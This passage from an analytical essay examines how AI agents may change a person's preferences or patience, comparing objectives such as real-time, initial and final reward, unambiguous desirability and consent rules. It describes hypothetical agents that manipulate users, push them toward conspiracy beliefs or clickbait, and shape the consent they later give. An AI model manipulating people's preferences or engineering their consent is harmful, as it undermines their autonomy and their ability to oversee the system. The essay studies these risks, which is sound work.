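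Carroll and colleagues describe a similar dispute about nudges. Paul and Sunstein (2019) call a nudge legitimate if the person afterwards judges herself better off, and both apps pass that test. Pettigrew (2022) replies that manipulation can produce that judgement, and suggests requiring her approval both before and after the nudge. Both apps fail this second test, so it rules out the helpful app as well as the harmful one.

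One objection is that the app may have informed her. If she seemed impatient because she could not picture a healthy shoulder, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model, then the third step is false, and her later judgement deserves more weight because it rests on better information. But this objection holds only if the app helped her picture recovery more accurately, and her approval alone doesn't show that it did.

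Another objection is that she may still approve after her old discount factor returns. Suppose the app helps for two days and γ_P then goes back to 0.5. She is now two steps from recovery, values finishing at 1.00, and is glad to be there, but partly because the first two sessions are behind her. If she judged the whole course on the day of recovery by the same discount factor, the four sessions would count for 16, 8, 4 and 2, a total of 30 against a recovery worth 10. Few people weigh past effort this way, and perhaps they are right not to. But if past effort counts for nothing, she would also be glad of a recovery worth 0.1 that had taken a hundred sessions.

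The argument also applies to education, since schools and parents change what children value and hope for thanks later. It implies that those thanks are not enough to justify the change, but a teacher can still justify it by other reasons, such as what the child can now understand or do.

The argument also doesn't show that the earlier standard is right. Nobody chose γ_P = 0.5 for good reasons either, and it may have come from poverty, tiredness or another app. But the agent picked the later standard, and may have picked it for its own gain.

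### Eight ways to choose a judge

If neither standard is right by default, a designer has to choose one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a DR-MDP, the model from the previous section in which the principal's reward function can change. Most of them differ in which reward function they use to score each step.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Why it appeals | A case where it fails |
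|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the sum of steps, each judged by her preferences at that step | the person living through a moment judges it | it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | the sum of steps, all judged by the preferences she ends with | hindsight is often wiser | it does the same to Bob, even with only one step |
| Initial reward | the sum of steps, all judged by the preferences she starts with | changing her seems to gain nothing | it pushes Derek into a life of poetry he hates |
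| Natural-shift reward | the sum of steps, each judged by the preferences she would probably have had by then under the inaction policy | it leaves room for her to change by herself | it shows a reader endless clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | real-time reward, using only policies that leave her preferences to develop as they would under inaction | it rules out influence | it rules out therapy that works by changing her outlook |
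| Myopic reward | the next step only, judged by her present preferences | the agent cannot invest in changing her | it shows clickbait to a trusting reader |
| Privileged reward | the sum of steps, all judged by one reward function that the designer picks | it is right if the designer picks correctly | it needs a correct choice, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Pareto efficiency with unambiguous desirability | no sum: the policy must be at least as good as inaction by every reward function she could come to have, and impossible to improve for one without loss to another | none of her possible selves loses | it often permits only inaction |

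Final reward makes a person's later approval the objective. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human ratings comes close to this, because a rater judges a reply after reading all of it, when it has already affected her.

Real-time reward can lead an agent to act against a preference that the principal never stops having, which is a worse problem than Bob's case suggests. Suppose that in her original state the principal values inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and that influence puts her in a state where she values inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction by 5 in both states. But the agent earns more while she is in the second state, so it influences her at every step except the last. Over ten steps it earns 185, compared with 50 for leaving her alone.

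Judging results by a person's initial reward can also lead an agent to stop her from developing new tastes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which players come to enjoy whatever job they do. If a player starts out wanting only to deliver plates, a robot that serves this preference has a reason to block her from picking up an onion, because she might come to like handling onions.

Natural-shift reward avoids freezing the reader's preferences, but it gives a bad result in the clickbait example. If the agent did nothing, the reader would keep trusting the feed, and a trusting reader values clickbait at 3 and an ordinary article at 2. The agent therefore shows her clickbait on all ten visits and scores 30. The actual reader loses her trust after the first visit and gets a total value of only 3.

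An objective that looks myopic may produce far-sighted behavior. Some recommenders choose each item greedily, but by its predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as how long the user will watch in this session. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system converges to a far-sighted agent's policy if designers keep retraining it on its own results and its predictions are accurate enough.

Privileged reward covers proposals to serve the person someone would be if she were better informed and thought more clearly. That person may be a good judge, but nobody can observe her, so a designer would have to guess what she wants.

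### The same numbers with opposite answers

Perhaps no formula works for every case. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and a personal-training app can nudge her to work out. She dislikes nudges while she is tired, but a nudge energises her, and then she wants more. Her two sets of values are the same as Bob's, and she too returns to her original state whenever the agent does nothing.

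Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. But an objective that uses only the numbers yields the same policy for both. One could reply that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues agree that the description is incomplete, but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant from people as rewards. They also aren't sure that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want to be left in peace.

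### A veto for every possible self

Unambiguous desirability tries to avoid the choice of judge. Here a "self" is the principal with one particular set of preferences, and each self scores a whole policy by its own reward function. A policy π passes if, for every reward function θ the principal could come to have,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop),

where EU_θ is the expected total by θ and π_noop is the inaction policy. Pareto efficiency then removes any policy that another passing policy could improve on for one self without loss to the rest. Nobody has to compare one self's points with another's.

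The rule can recommend action. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook prefers cooking and the future teacher prefers teaching, but every self thinks that staying stuck is worst. The rule therefore permits encouraging either career and excludes inaction.

In most of their other examples, though, at least one self prefers inaction to every other option, and that is enough to rule the others out. Bob's usual self loses 110 whenever the agent shows him a conspiracy theory, so the agent may never do it. Tired Diana likewise blocks every nudge. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule is likely to recommend inaction in most real settings because inaction always passes, but Taylor's case shows that this isn't enough to make the rule recommend it. The rule recommends inaction when selves veto the alternatives, and the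 number of selves with a veto grows with the agent's power, because every state the agent could put someone into adds another self. If an app could make a patient despise exercise, the self that despises exercise could veto helping her, even if the app never used that power.

### When the discount factor moves

If the rule is applied literally to the four-step patient, the app should help. The DR-MDP lets the reward for a single step vary but weights every step equally, which amounts to giving both selves a discount factor of 1. Raising γ_P from 0.5 to 0.8 doesn't change the reward for any step, since a session still counts as −1 and recovery as 10. Both selves therefore score the plan at 10 − 4 = 6, and their disagreement disappears.

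A discount factor weights a whole sequence, so it can't simply become part of each step's reward. Suppose a designer tries, multiplying the reward on day t by γ_Pᵗ and using whatever γ_P she has that day. If the app raises γ_P to 0.8 on the first two days only, the real-time total is

−1 − 0.8 − 0.25 − 0.125 + 0.625 = −1.55.

That value is lower than the plan's value at either discount factor, because it gives an early session the higher weight and the recovery the lower weight. It does not match anyone's view of the plan.

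The framework needs each judge to score the entire path from a stated date, with her own reward function and her own discount factor:

V_θ,γ(π) = the expected sum of γᵗ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

With this addition, the patient at γ_P = 0.5 values the plan at −1.25 and vetoes it. She would also veto help from three steps away, where the plan is worth −0.50 to her. If a principal plans perfectly with a constant γ_P, her original self never gains from an intervention that changes only her discount factor. Her options stay the same, and she was already choosing the best of them by her own standard, so any change in what she does is normally worse by that standard and never better. Under unambiguous desirability, γ_P can therefore be raised only where this doesn't change what she does, or where she was exactly indifferent between the old choice and the new one.

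Reducing the burden is easier to defend. If a session really feels half as hard from now on, her experience of effort has changed, and there is a case for counting what she feels when she exercises. With that lower effort and her original discount factor, the plan is worth 0.38 from three steps away. A discount factor, by contrast, determines how much the experiences of one day count on another, and nobody feels it the way they feel effort.

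Several papers supply parts of the missing framework. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) gives a decision maker a different discount factor at each time step and looks for a compromise among the resulting preferences. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) lets the whole discount function change with age, identifies which of these functions lead people to change their plans, and shows that a rational policy exists for someone who foresees her own inconsistency. In both papers, the discounting changes on a schedule that no other party controls. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that step-by-step rewards with a constant discount can express a goal if a person's preferences satisfy a condition tied to that constant. The result leaves open what to do when someone else changes the constant midway.

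Nofshin and colleagues let an agent set the principal's discount factor, γ_P, but they judge the result by her stated goal. None of these works both lets an agent change γ_P and gives a rule for choosing which value of γ_P to use when evaluating the change.

Reinforcement learning researchers may have paid the question little attention because they often use discounting for convenience. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences, while engineers often tune it because discounting keeps infinite sums finite and helps algorithms converge. This tuning can have ethical consequences. For example, an agent that scored the patient's rewards with its own γ_A of 0.99 would value the four-step plan at 5.67 and conclude that she should exercise.

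Another option is to require agreement only across a set of reasonable discount factors. Because experts disagree about the right rate for public projects, *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) studies a cautious rule that judges a plan by its worst case over a set of discount structures. If the set for the patient runs from 0.5 to 0.8, the worst value is −1.25, so the app should do nothing. If it runs from 0.75 to 0.95, the worst value is 0.43, so the app should help. The case for helping therefore depends on having a good reason to exclude 0.5.

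### The long-run self

For present-biased people, economists have a candidate for such a reason. Suppose a session due today costs the patient 1 and brings a benefit of 1.6 tomorrow, and that she halves everything that isn't immediate (β = 0.5) but discounts no further (δ = 1). The session is then worth

- the day before: 0.5 × (1.6 − 1) = 0.3
- on the day: 0.5 × 1.6 − 1 = −0.2

Until the day of the session, she wants to do it. The long-run standard of O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) removes β and keeps δ, which makes the session worth 0.6. This is how she views every day except the present one. An app that offsets β for a day therefore gets her to do what she wanted the day before, so she approved of the session before the app intervened.

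This defence doesn't extend to the four-step patient. With a constant γ_P of 0.5, she would also have rejected the plan at any earlier date, because moving the whole plan into the future shrinks its value without changing its sign. Whether the long-run standard supports changing her patience therefore depends on which kind of impatience she has, and Heidhues and Strack showed how hard that is to infer from behaviour.

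The standard has critics even where it applies. Bernheim and Rangel (2009) prefer to count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, unless there is separate evidence that some of her choices were mistakes. The patient chooses the session the day before and rejects it on the day, so neither option counts as better on their test. To favor her earlier choice, an economist would need evidence that she misjudges something on the day, and a strong preference for comfort now isn't evidence of that by itself.

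Addiction may provide evidence that some choices are mistakes. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) describes a model in which a cue, such as the sight of a drug, briefly shifts weight from a person's long-run utility to her short-run utility. A policy maker may then treat her choices during those episodes as mistakes. But the paper separates how she decides from the standard for judging her welfare, and describes its equation linking the two as a modelling assumption with no normative force.

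A different criticism concerns whose preferences count. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) compares long-run utility with a Pareto condition across a person's selves at different dates. Under this condition, a course is better overall if one self strictly prefers it and all the others are indifferent. Long-run utility violates this even without present bias. Suppose that γ_P is 0.5 and a session takes effort costing 1 today and brings a benefit of 2 tomorrow. Today's self is indifferent, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. Tomorrow's self strictly prefers the session because she gets the benefit without the effort, and later selves are indifferent. The Pareto condition therefore ranks the session above skipping it, while long-run utility ranks them equally.

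Counting the preferences of each day's self can change the answer a great deal. If the four-step patient exercises until she recovers, the plan's remaining value at her unchanged γ_P of 0.5 is −1.25 on the first day, −0.50 on the second, and then 1, 4 and 10. Two selves lose and three gain, so the Pareto condition doesn't settle whether she should exercise. Adding the five values gives 13.25, strongly in favour of exercise, but this sum counts the recovery five times and the first session only once, so it favours patience by construction.

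These disagreements affect practical conclusions. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) studies loans to borrowers who can be mistaken for more patient ones. Over a long enough horizon, the loans serve the borrower well when judged by a benchmark discount factor higher than her true one. The paper attributes its conflict with earlier results to the welfare criterion, because judging the loans by the borrower's realised preferences can give a different answer.

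The right standard may also depend on what caused the change. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) considers people whose preferences can change between two stages of a decision. If someone gives in to temptation, her original preferences seem the better standard, but if she falls ill or becomes a parent, the new ones seem more appropriate. The paper calculates welfare under both standards without choosing between them. An app that raises γ_P fits neither case, since the patient has not lost self-control and her circumstances have not changed.

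### Averaging selves, and paying to become more patient

Philosophers have debated whether one standard can apply to a person who changes. According to Carroll and colleagues, Derek Parfit doubted that anyone can evaluate a life from outside time, because every evaluation comes from some moment within it. He discussed a "present-aim theory", which holds that it is rational to act on one's current aims. This resembles judging by initial preferences, with the starting point reset at every decision.

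Pettigrew (2019), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person maximise a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Let w be the weight on the patient with γ_P = 0.5, and give the rest to the patient with γ_P = 0.8. The average favours the plan if

−1.25w + 1.14(1 − w) > 0,

which holds when w is below about 48%.

That figure depends on treating the two scales as comparable. *Comparative Patience* (2024) warns that comparing sums under two different discount sequences can be comparing "apples to oranges" unless one first normalises them. A common normalisation multiplies each value by 1 − γ, so that a reward of 1 every day forever is worth 1 whatever γ is. The two values then become −0.625 and 0.229, and the average favours the plan only if w is below about 27%. The patient's choices can't show which scale is right, because rescaling all of one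 self's values doesn't change her choices.

Carroll and colleagues see two further difficulties. If the person reconsiders the weights at each decision, her plans may become inconsistent, and an agent that had changed her could also affect the weights. The second difficulty is that it is unclear whether weights and utilities are separate. When Bob says how bad it would be to become a happy conspiracy theorist, he has presumably already considered how much that future Bob should count.

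*The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference* (Becker and Mulligan, 1997) models people who can change their own discount factors. A person can spend time and money on making future pleasures more vivid, which raises the weight she gives them, and she stops when spending more would no longer make her better off. In this model, patience is something a sensible person might invest in, like education, and an app that helps her do so looks like a useful service.

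The person in the model assesses the investment with the discount factor she will have after making it. Judged that way, raising γ_P to 0.8 is worth 1.14 to the four-step patient. Judged by her present discount factor, the change would make her carry out a plan worth −1.25, and she would give something up to avoid it. The model explains why people who think ahead might invest in becoming more patient, but it doesn't remove the circularity of judging that investment by the discount factor it produces.

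If a real impatient person pays for a course in thinking about the future, her preferences can't be fully described by the value of recovery and a constant γ_P of 0.5. She may be present-biased, think that she pictures the future badly, or want to be more patient than she is.

### Preferences about one's preferences

Wanting to be more patient is a preference about one's own preferences. The DR-MDP can express such a preference only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that a reward function can evaluate the change from one reward function to another. The patient could then give a positive rating to becoming more patient and a negative rating to an app making her less patient, whatever she thinks of today's session.

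Kanwal and Tran use such higher-order preferences as limits on what an agent may do while it tries to improve someone's well-being. They propose five:

- inner coherence: the conflict among her wants, goals, commitments and values stays below a limit
- reflective endorsement: at the end, looking back, her dissatisfaction with the whole course stays below a limit
- bounded influence: her preferences stay within a set distance of where a baseline policy would have taken them, both in total and at each step
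- epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences don't grow
- empowerment: the less certain the agent is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open

The argument about later approval also applies to reflective endorsement, because the principal judges with the preferences she has at the end. If the changes last, she would endorse both the recovery app and the viewing app on reflection.

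Bounded influence works better here. The baseline is inaction, and distance is the change in γ_P. The recovery app moves γ_P by 0.3 on each of two days, a total of 0.6, while the viewing app moves it by 0.2 every day indefinitely. With a total limit of 1 and a daily limit of 0.3, the recovery app can finish its work and the viewing app has to stop after five days. But the same limit applies whether γ_P rises or falls, so it allows five days of lost exercise and would prevent a patient who needed a month of help from getting it.

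Inner coherence depends on the direction in which γ_P changes. The patient wants to recover. When she is two steps away, she is about to exercise, so lowering γ_P makes her momentary wants conflict with that goal. When she is four steps away, they already conflict, and raising γ_P reconciles them. However, an app could reconcile them just as well by talking her out of wanting to recover, so the five limits have to work together. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large the limits should be or claim that their list is the only correct one. They also note that doing nothing is a poor baseline when a person's existing preferences reflect something harmful, such as addiction, and that a human tutor might be a better baseline for a teaching system.

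### Consent, and consent that the agent has shaped

Asking the principal in advance seems simpler than any of these formulas. A person who agrees to an intervention beforehand has approved it with preferences that it did not create. But she may change her mind. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and help her order fast food. Her first request was meant for this situation, but she might also have reconsidered and decided that the diet was a mistake.

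Consent also means little if the agent influenced it. Suppose the app raises the four-step patient's γ_P to 0.8 for a day and asks her that day whether it should keep it there for the rest of her treatment. She values the plan at 1.14 and agrees. Without the first intervention, she would have valued it at −1.25 and refused. The viewing app can use the same method by lowering γ_P to 0.3 when she is two steps from recovery, then asking whether she would like fewer reminders to exercise. She would sincerely agree.

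If the principal discounts hyperbolically, the agent can get either answer by choosing when to ask, without changing the principal's discount rate, effort costs or preferences.

A natural fix is to count the patient's consent only if she gives it in a state she would have reached under the inaction policy, on a date the agent did not choose. If each intervention wears off overnight, the app can ask on a day when it has sent nothing. If the effects last, months of use may leave no day when she is in such a state. The designer could then ask her before she first opens the app, preferably through someone with nothing to gain, such as her physiotherapist. Alternatively, the app could estimate what she would have said if she had never used it, as the counterfactual agent does in the section on reward tampering. This carries the same risk of ignoring good reasons she has discovered since.

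In these examples, the party asking for permission spoils the consent by producing the answer. Influence alone doesn't spoil consent, because no consent is free of it. Friends, advertisements and earlier apps will have influenced her in any case.

The right to withdraw raises the same difficulty. If the patient can cancel at any moment, present bias may lead her to cancel exactly when the help is due, but if she can never cancel, she has no protection when she learns something new. A day's notice is a possible compromise, and its effect depends on the kind of impatience. The present-biased patient values today's session at −0.2 but tomorrow's at 0.3, so she does not want to cancel tomorrow's help. The patient with a constant γ_P of 0.5 rejects the four-step plan whether it starts today or tomorrow, so she cancels, and the app should leave her alone unless she has some other reason to want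 its help. The notice period protects neither patient if the app can change γ_P for longer than a day, because she will then decide whether to cancel using the γ_P the app has given her.
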